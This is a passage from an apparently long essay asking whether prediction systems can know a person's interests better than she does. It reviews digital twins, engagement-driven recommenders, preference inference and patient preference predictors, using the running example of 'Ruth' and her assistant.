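Some of the simulations' success came from finding facts in the transcript. In a sample of 200 participants, the interview stated the answer to about 10 percent of the survey questions and implied the answer to another 31 percent. For example, one participant mentioned having been on disability benefits for 17 years, and so almost certainly had no supervisor at work. The interviews were much less helpful on political and moral attitudes. But finding facts doesn't explain all of the success, because the simulations did better than demographics alone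 even on questions the interview had not clearly answered.

These results don't show whether the simulations would do better than a friend because, as *Identity from the Outside* points out, the study did not use judges who knew the participants intimately. A husband or wife might match more than 73 percent of someone's answers, or fewer. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, which develops such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the study afterwards.

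### Why other digital twins did worse

A large test at about the same time had much less encouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, finances and background. They then invited those people to take part in 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

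The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.20 on average. If we again picked two people at random and used their twins to guess which of them would give the higher answer, we would be right about 56 percent of the time. Twins given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.145, so the hundreds of extra answers helped only a little.

The extra information made almost no difference to how close the twins came to the person's actual answer. A perfect match scored 1 and the largest possible miss scored 0, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. Twins with all the data averaged 0.748, twins with only demographics averaged 0.746, and a model that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

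Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can rise while the accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both, missing each by one point. The full twins might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order. The right order might be enough for someone recruiting for night shifts, but Ruth has to choose for herself and would gain little from learning that she minds short nights more than another applicant does.

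Before this test, twins made from the same data had looked much better. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by an overlapping team, reported that the twins matched people's answers with 72 percent accuracy, or 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own answers when retested. That is close to the normalised score of Park's interview simulations. But *Twin-2K-500* did not compare the twins with simulations that used only demographics. It also used well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the language model's training data. Most of the apparent success disappeared in the later test, which used new questions and included the missing comparison.

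Part of the remaining disagreement with Park and colleagues comes from different calculations. Peng and colleagues measured how well the twins predicted which people would give higher answers to each question, whereas Park and colleagues measured how well the simulation predicted which of each person's scores would be higher. Their best simulations reached an average correlation of 0.86 on the Big Five, far above the 0.56 from Facebook likes, but the difference can't show how much the technology has improved since 2015. Simulations given only demographics already reached 0.73, although their typical error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average score. If most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, a model can get much of the pattern of Ruth's scores right by describing most people.

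The questions differed too. The General Social Survey asks about settled opinions and facts about people's lives, which are what people talk about when they tell their life stories, while many of Peng's studies put people in situations that their earlier answers had not covered. The choice of language model may also matter, though when Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none raised the correlation above 0.23.

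Park and colleagues checked whether their own simulations had the same fault. Those given only demographics did, agreeing with a generic simulation 75 percent of the time and with the actual person 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers added, they agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the person 73 percent of the time. Rich information can therefore make a simulation more like the individual than like a generic person, at least on subjects that the information covers.

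Two-hour interviews about participants' lives and values did not help predict what they would do with real money. In one of Park's games, participants could share $5 with a stranger or keep it, and in another they could pay into a common pool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations that had both interviews and surveys missed participants' choices by an average of 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Ruth's messages may likewise be a better guide to her opinions about work than to what she will do when an employer offers her another $60,000.

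Both teams found that the simulations behaved more rationally than the people they were copying. Peng's twins also tended to answer factual questions correctly when real people got them wrong. A twin of Ruth might therefore choose between the jobs using better information about tax and sleep research than she has. That counts as an error if the goal is to predict what Ruth would say. It could bring the answer closer to her informed preference, but only if the twin weighted money and sleep as she does, and Peng's twins tended to default to a typical person's answers.

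## Does predicting what people choose show what is good for them?

Digital twins are still mostly research projects, but billions of people already use software that predicts their behaviour. A recommender system ranks items such as videos, posts or products by predicting how a user will respond to each one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* groups film suggestions on Netflix and product suggestions on Amazon with the algorithms behind social media feeds.

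Many of these systems treat what people do as evidence of what they want. But if choosing something proved that it was good for the chooser, Ruth's assistant could never be right to disagree with her. It would only have to predict that she would take the $140,000 job, and then recommend it.

### How a recommender learns

A common design gives every user and every item a list of numbers, called a vector. To score an item for a user, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Suppose Ruth's vector is (2, −1), a cooking video's is (1.5, 0.5) and a boxing video's is (0.5, 2). The cooking video scores 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 and the boxing video scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −1, so the cooking video goes higher in her feed.

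The software starts with arbitrary numbers in each vector, compares the resulting scores with what users did, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, so nobody has to decide what the numbers stand for. After many rounds, people who respond to the same things have similar vectors, and Ruth sees videos that held the attention of people like her. Large platforms combine several predictions. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

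In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that software of this kind predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did, even though people who know each other well ought to have an advantage. *It's No Joke*, a short account of the research, describes 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, and a set of 33 jokes. People were still reluctant to rely on the software, partly because they thought a human's way of choosing was easier to understand.

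Jokes are about the easiest case for inferring benefit from prediction, because people rate a joke after hearing it and amusement is most of what a joke is for. By contrast, people click on something before they experience it, and they can watch videos for an hour without being glad of it afterwards. A system trained on clicks or viewing time will predict those, whatever the user thinks of them later. The joke study also compared the software's predictions with other people's, not with the listeners' own forecasts of what would amuse them.

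### When more engagement means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. The platform in the model aims only to make users happy, not to make a profit, but it can observe only what they do.

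The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gains an average value of *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else with the time. After each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more, so it gets through an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items before it has had enough. But each item also has a probability *p* of triggering the impulse to see another one, whatever the reflective self wants. The user therefore sees an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items, which add no value and still cost *W* each. This gives two formulas:

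Value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the value of a visit would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform altogether.

Suppose each item is worth 2, the user's time is worth 1, and *q* is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content harder to stop watching.

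| Chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another | Average items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measured its success by items viewed would appear to be improving through most of the table. It could continue until the average visit lasted 20 items. At that point the user would get nothing from the platform, and any further step would drive the user away. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

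Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform removed the impulsive pull completely and offered content that stayed interesting for longer, with *q* at about 0.93, the average visit would also last 14 items, but it would be worth 14 to the user instead of 6. The platform can't distinguish these cases by average visit length.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when people aren't watching on impulse, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising value if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally good. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

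The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That is reasonable for potato chips, but people can also plan too strictly. Someone who plans to spend the evening on an accounting course but watches a comedy instead may have needed the rest. The formulas don't show which self is right, because the model's designers decided in advance that the reflective self is.

### What people say about their own feeds

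Milli and colleagues used Twitter's algorithm to compare engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in a mixed order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

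Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher, a very small difference, and rated its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm chooses their tweets, which is what its engineers had designed it to achieve.

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They made readers feel angrier and more anxious, though also slightly happier, and left them with a worse opinion of their political opponents. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than most Twitter users, and they rated every tweet, including some they would normally have scrolled past. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, so the audit doesn't show that anyone's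 life got worse.

### Time that people would rather not spend

Economists have tried to measure how much social media use people would avoid if they could. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers offered some of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

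Other participants could set daily time limits for particular apps, which took effect the following day. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 89 percent did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which strongly suggests they expected to use the apps more than they wanted to without it.

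Combining these results with an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31 percent less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A recommender that perfectly predicted what these people would watch would have predicted the unwanted minutes too.

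The participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones. A platform with their records might well have predicted their use more accurately than they did, but known less than they did about how much they wanted to use their phones, which was the preference that mattered to them.

Using social media less had little effect on average wellbeing. In the group that received payments, overall wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. The rise of 0.04 standard deviations in the group with time limits was not statistically reliable either.

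A much larger experiment, which asked people to leave a platform completely, also found small benefits. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid some to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one week. On a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, the six-week Facebook group improved by 0.060 standard deviations relative to the one-week group. The average effect of psychological interventions in an earlier review was 0.27. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

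People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way, so the experiment mainly compares these platforms with other phone apps. Participants had also agreed to leave for $25 a week, so they may have valued the platforms less than other users did. The experiment took place during an election campaign, which is an unusual time to measure mood.

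These results don't support a simple answer either way. People use social media more than they want to, but most participants in the 2020 experiment felt that their smartphones made their lives better. Economists estimate that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users, while the estimated loss from overuse of all platforms is about $20 billion a year. I would not put much weight on the larger figures, because economists usually estimate such values from what people would pay to keep something or accept to give it up, which is another kind of choice.

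Someone can also make a sensible choice and still be worse off than they might have been. Allcott and colleagues point out that some users would prefer a platform not to exist, but stay on it because everyone they know is there. Their staying is not a lapse of self-control, and a recommender's record of their daily visits doesn't show that they would prefer the platform not to exist.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

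Judging that someone watches too much requires a view about which of their actions are mistakes. Kleinberg et al. (2023) call tasks like this "inversion problems", in which a system has to infer from behaviour a mental state that the data do not directly measure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system could not solve them from behaviour alone, however much it observed.

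They describe a person as having a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants to take it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and errors. An observer can see the actions but not the reward function or the planner.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has four tens.

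These explanations give Alice opposite goals, but both predict that she will call, because in each she has a different belief about Bob's hand. If Bob has a weak hand, the Alice who wanted money judged the situation correctly and the Alice who wanted Bob to win got it wrong. If he has the four tens, it is the other way round.

In real life we could watch Alice play when she already knew Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well, however many situations we observe. If someone has reward function *R* and planner *p*, we can reverse all their wants to get −*R* and replace *p* with a planner that pursues the opposite of any goal it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so if Ruth wants money and pursues it competently, she acts exactly as she would if she hated money and bungled every attempt to avoid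 it.

The second description of Ruth is absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Reversing both components adds only a few symbols to the program, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

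Some bad explanations are even simpler. One is that Ruth wants nothing and just follows fixed rules. Another is that she wants whatever she does and never makes a mistake, which is roughly what a platform assumes when it treats viewing time as a measure of preference. A sensible explanation has to be longer because it must specify when she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it must be longer but don't prove it. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so their results apply only to languages that meet a condition they consider reasonable.

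The result applies to human observers as well. Friends often agree about which of Ruth's choices were mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". The proof therefore doesn't show that an AI could never know Ruth's interests better than she does. It shows that nobody could work them out from her behaviour without assuming something about what she is likely to want or how she is likely to go wrong. (It also takes for granted that she has settled preferences to find, which is a separate question.)

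A common assumption is that people are roughly rational but make random slips, so they choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption works well if the slips are random. But if Ruth stays up scrolling every night and regrets it every morning, a system using this assumption would conclude that she prefers scrolling to sleep.

Allcott and colleagues instead assume that what people choose for tomorrow deserves more weight than what they do when the phone is in their hand. An observer can also ask people what they want. Speech is behaviour too, so this only helps if we assume that people usually mean what they say. Evidence about how someone reached a decision could help as well. If we knew that Alice had calculated the odds and ignored Bob's manner, we would have good reason to think she was after the money.

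Ruth's assistant has some of this evidence, because her messages include comments on her own choices. "I should never have agreed to nights" is a better guide to what she wants than the fact that she worked them. The assistant has also learned from human writing, so it has probably picked up many ordinary assumptions about what counts as a mistake. But people disagree about what is rational, both within and between cultures, and Ruth may reject some of those assumptions.

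### Making a prediction come true

What people see can change what they like, so a system can improve its results by changing a user's preferences, which we have so far treated as fixed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used the same kind of score as in the cooking example, the product of a user's vector and an item's vector. A system can raise that score either by finding an item that suits the user better or by shifting the user's preferences towards the items on offer.

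A recommendation system can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people who hold them behave more predictably. If engineers train a system to maximise engagement over many visits, the training will favour recommendations that move people towards those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they could measure exactly. A system trained to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one trained to maximise only the immediate response. But when the researchers judged the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the long-term system scored about zero (−0.08) and the short-term system scored 1.99.

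The researchers also trained a long-term system whose recommendations had to score well by two further standards: the users' original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random content. Its engagement score fell to 5.28, but its score by the original preferences rose to 6.21.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that a system would do better by changing users' preferences, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. People's tastes also change for good reasons, so a system that kept everyone's preferences where they started would give poor advice about music and even worse advice about careers.

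Still, the possibility makes accurate predictions weaker evidence of what is good for a person. Suppose Ruth's assistant predicts that she will come to prefer the lower-paid job, and for the next month her daily news summary leads with articles about burnout. If she changes her mind, the prediction counts as correct whether the articles told her something true and important about night work or a month of gloomy stories wore her down.

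### Asking people instead of watching them

Instead of relying on clicks and viewing time, platforms can survey users, wait to see how they feel later, or let them control what they see. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the length of people's visits with how satisfied they say they are afterwards. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching. Surveys produce far less data than clicks do, but a platform could use a small number of answers to learn when to trust its engagement data.

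Minimising regret alone would not work, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret. Giving people what they ask for can also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets according to that user's answers, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and almost all of the reduction in hostility from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A real platform might do better, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. But people may sincerely prefer a feed that misinforms them about their opponents.

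Return visits are another possible signal of value. In the model with two selves, the impulsive self can keep someone on the platform, but only the reflective self decides to go there. If that were true of real people, coming back the next day would be better evidence of value than staying for another hour. But people can also come back out of habit. In the time-limit experiment, more than 70 percent of participants said that they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, probably without much reflection.

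User controls have produced some of the most encouraging evidence, though mostly in researchers' experiments. Most large platforms and devices already let people limit their screen time, but Allcott and colleagues report that few people use these tools, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. The 89 percent who set limits in the experiment did so with a survey that guided them through choosing limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal. Most built-in tools also let people override a limit immediately. Allcott and colleagues randomly gave some participants a version that made them wait two, five or 20 minutes first, on the theory that a temptation may pass during the wait, while someone with a real need can still get through. As of June 2026, they had not determined how long the wait should be.

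Only some people want this kind of help. About 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. A platform could not safely apply one rule to both groups, and it would have to ask people which group they were in. Ruth's assistant could likewise ask her which of her past decisions she would make again, and whether she wants its help in sticking to a plan. Some people can't answer such questions at all, and Ruth's answers might be wrong, but her answers would be evidence that no record of her behaviour could replace.

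## Can a model speak for patients who cannot speak for themselves?

If an accident left Ruth in a coma, someone else would have to decide about her treatment. Most people never write an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Without one, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this substituted judgment. Researchers have measured how well surrogates do it, and some have begun to compare them with software.

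### How often relatives get it right

Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what she wants, so they ask people who can still answer to imagine being in one. One study asked patients to imagine that a stroke had left them unconscious and on a breathing machine for months, with little hope of recovery. The patients said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time.

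Surrogates whom the patient had chosen predicted the patient's wishes no more accurately than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed those wishes with the patient were no more accurate than those who had not. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates predicted more accurately if they had talked with the patient or listened to the patient talk about values. *I Wish I Knew* summarises more recent research on couples, which suggests that talking mainly makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

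Even 68 percent may overstate how well surrogates know a particular patient's wishes, because a surrogate can often be right by guessing what most people would want. In a study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates correctly predicted 96 percent of patients' answers about whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who said yes for everyone would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. When the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, 19 patients preferred the procedure, and only two of their surrogates predicted this.

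Surrogates' own attitudes also interfere with their judgments. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people deciding for a partner thought they should follow the partner's wishes, but its interviews and survey suggested that they could not entirely set aside their own. Some of their errors may have come from being more or less willing than the partner to take risks.

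### Predicting from people like the patient

If surrogates mostly know what people in general want, a rule about people in general should do about as well. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) built such a rule from opinion surveys. It used only the patient's prognosis, and predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and surrogates 78.4 percent. Both figures are probably above 68 percent because these scenarios were easier.

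Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version in 2014, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, large surveys would record people's demographics, health, values and relevant experiences, along with the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which choices. Hospital staff would then enter a patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would estimate how likely the patient was to want each treatment. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin, 2018) gives a toy example in which 90 percent of unmarried 34-year-old men with a college degree prefer one treatment to another. The model would then estimate a 90 percent chance that a patient of that description does too. Rid and Wendler meant the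 predictor mainly to help surrogates, who would still make the decision with the doctors.

### Predicting from the patient's own words

A population model tends to be wrong about unusual people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 26-year-old woman who was in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She depended on artificial feeding, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would want it to continue. A population model might find that most young women like her would not. Earp and colleagues want a model that could detect if she was an exception and would want the feeding to continue.

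The proposed personalised predictor would be a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. While still well, patients could add answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, or make a series of choices designed to reveal their priorities. Relatives could contribute what they know. Developers could give the medical material more weight than, say, a shopping history by showing it to the model more often during training.

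The model would predict which treatment the patient would want and how she would want others to decide, including how far to involve her family. It would estimate how certain and how strong these preferences were. At least at first, surrogates with legal authority would decide what weight to give its output. Ruth's assistant, with its eight years of messages, already has much of the material such a model would need.

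### The tests so far

Earp's group had not finished and formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Others have tested simpler systems. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used clinical data of the kind found in health records, and a third used richer information about personal preferences. When the models were tested on people whose data had not been used in training, accuracy reached 70.6 percent, and all three predicted participants' choices better than their partners did.

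In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, a doctor and an AI researcher who had read the study put the partners' accuracy at about 58 percent, based on some 800 couples. Many partners had said they didn't know, so part of the models' lead may come from always giving an answer. The presenters were also struck that facts such as age and sex predicted more than personal values did. The 70.6 percent figure means little without the score for predicting the most common answer for everyone.

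Language models have reached similar figures, but with artificial patients. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 of them from the real answers of people who had had cancer. Each artificial patient answered 48 questions, choosing between two treatments by weighing survival against health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 percent of the other 20. Given only five, it managed 53 percent, barely better than chance. Cheng's team called GPT-4's performance comparable to that of surrogates, but no surrogates took part, so the comparison is with other studies that used different questions.

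A second test, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, May 2026), used 605 artificial kidney patients whose preferences differed more. After seeing one earlier choice by each patient, GPT-4 predicted which of two kidneys the patient would accept with 75.5 percent accuracy, which rose to 80.0 percent after five choices. One choice reveals little about anybody, so much of that accuracy probably reflects what nearly everyone wants from a kidney. Because a statistical model generated their answers, the artificial patients also had fixed priorities, which real patients may not have.

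The highest figure, 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype, comes from the National University of Singapore's project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. The university gives no sample size or comparison with relatives. The system also helps people who can still make their own decisions think through their options, so some of the agreement could come from its influence on them.

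To defend their proposal, Earp and colleagues also cite the 85 percent accuracy of the interview-based simulations of American adults. But that was the normalised score, and it came from a general survey of attitudes, not from decisions about treatment.

### Evidence about the group and evidence about the person

Critics of these predictors often object that even accurate ones would rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Sharadin compares this objection to a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 percent of the blue buses in her city, but a somewhat reliable witness says that this one belonged to the only other operator. The bus still very probably belonged to the Blue Bus Company, yet most American courts would not find against the company on that basis. Legal scholars generally want some evidence about this particular bus.

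Sharadin then imagines a hospital that overrides a patient's own advance directive. The patient has refused palliative care in exactly her present circumstances, but 99.94 percent of people like her want it, so the doctors provide it. No supporter of predictors proposes this. But because people can be mistaken about what they want, a hospital with good enough statistics may be more likely than the directive to give her what she really prefers. Sharadin suspects that she would still have a real complaint, though it is hard to say what it would be. He concludes that anyone troubled by purely statistical evidence in court should also be troubled by it in hospital. John (2018) shares the unease in *Messy autonomy* and discusses it as a worry about disrespecting the patient's autonomy.

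This objection does little to show that the model is wrong about the patient, because a disrespectful prediction can still be correct. Sharadin (2019) makes another point, in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, that does bear on accuracy. Someone has to choose which facts about patients go into a model and how to weigh them, and there may be several reasonable ways to do it. Two good models could therefore give different answers about the same woman if one treats her mainly as a young graduate and the other as a devout Catholic.

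Earp and colleagues designed the personalised version partly to meet the first objection, since it would draw on the patient's own words. They also think critics hold software to a higher standard than they hold relatives. If a daughter remembers her father saying that he would refuse a ventilator, doctors will believe her even if she doesn't know why he said it. Many patients can't explain their preferences either. A language model could point to a reason. For example, it might find an old email in which the patient, upset that a stroke had left a friend's father unable to communicate, wrote that he would not want doctors to prolong his own life in that condition.

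The email would be good evidence, and the family could read it for themselves. The model's statement that it based its prediction on the email would be weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its output, much as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. A fine-tuned model may also fall back on the most common view in its original training data, as many digital twins did. Starke and a colleague raised this problem before he built his own predictor. Earp and colleagues regard it as a technical matter that depends on how developers fine-tune the model, and agree that only experiments can settle it.

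*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a model is unnecessary where good personal evidence exists and can't help where it doesn't. This seems to overlook evidence that exists but is hard to find. Ruth may have written about hospitals forty times in eight years, in messages to a dozen people, and no relative has read them all. A model that found those messages would be useful even if the family then ignored its prediction.

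### Answers given in good health

All these accuracy figures depend on hypothetical answers, which may differ from what people would choose in a real emergency. People may give the answer that sounds brave or considerate, and they may also be misinformed. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) studied 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the Swiss part of the same survey that Starke's team used. Those who overestimated CPR survival rates were more likely to want CPR.

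A model trained on answers that rest on a mistaken belief will learn to predict the wishes that belief produces. Suppose a man wants CPR only because he thinks most people survive it. These studies would count the model as right for predicting that he wants it and his wife as wrong for saying he would refuse, even if she is right about what he would choose once he knew the odds. The studies measure how accurately stated preferences are predicted, and informed preferences may differ.

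Preferences also change as people become ill. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of them, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences during the study. Changes were associated with hopelessness or depression, misunderstanding the prognosis, and shifts in health.

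An earlier review, which *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites in support of AI predictors, found that most patients' preferences were stable and about 30 percent changed. Murali and colleagues' result differs partly because they counted anyone who changed at least once, including people who later changed back. Studies that asked more often also found more change, and Murali and colleagues point out that earlier reviews relied on studies that asked only twice, a short time apart. The people studied differed as well. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) found that among 5,646 older Americans, not all of them ill, 700 (12 percent) changed their preferences over eight years.

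Some care preferences are more stable than others. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a small study of frail older people, 86 percent were consistent about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61 percent about the importance of extending life. Decisions about ventilators and CPR often depend on how much the patient values extending life. If a quarter of patients have reversed a yes-or-no preference since they last recorded it, a model that reads every record perfectly will still be wrong about those patients.

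Defenders reply that relatives face the same difficulties. Earp and colleagues point out that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who never recovers, and that a patient who does recover may no longer think as she did before. They suggest comparing relatives and models on the same hypothetical questions and, where possible, studying people who are about to lose the capacity to decide, using the wishes they state just beforehand as the standard. A model could also learn from messages the patient sent last month, when her relatives may not have seen her for a year. These are fair reasons to use a predictor alongside the family, but they don't make hypothetical answers a better guide to what is good for the patient, even if relatives are tested against the same answers.

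### What it means to beat a relative

Starke's study gives some reason to think that a model can predict a person's stated wishes better than the person's partner can. That could matter a great deal to a patient with no family, or to a husband and parents who disagree. But outperforming relatives is a weak test, since the 2007 rule matched their accuracy using only the patient's prognosis. A personalised model should also have to outperform a rule like that.

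As with the personality questionnaires, the model's predictions are scored against the patient's own answers, so a model that is right 70 percent of the time gets three in ten wrong. A patient who can speak could give those answers herself if asked, so the model's accuracy does not show that it knows better than she does.

Patients do make mistakes about CPR, and many will want something different after six months of illness. A model might one day foresee such a change better than the patient does. None of these tests measured that, because they scored the models against what people said at the time. A doctor who thinks a conscious patient misunderstands CPR can tell her how many people survive it and ask her again, without having to predict her informed preference.

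## Does access to one's own mind give authority over one's own interests?

When a patient says that her chest hurts, her doctor may wonder what is causing the pain but will not ask her to prove that she feels it. People normally accept a person's sincere statements about their own mind without asking for evidence, and philosophers call this standing first-person authority. Ruth has it when she says that she is tired, or that she wants the higher-paid job. Whether it also makes her the authority on which job is good for her depends on where it comes from and what it covers.

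### Pain, belief and intention

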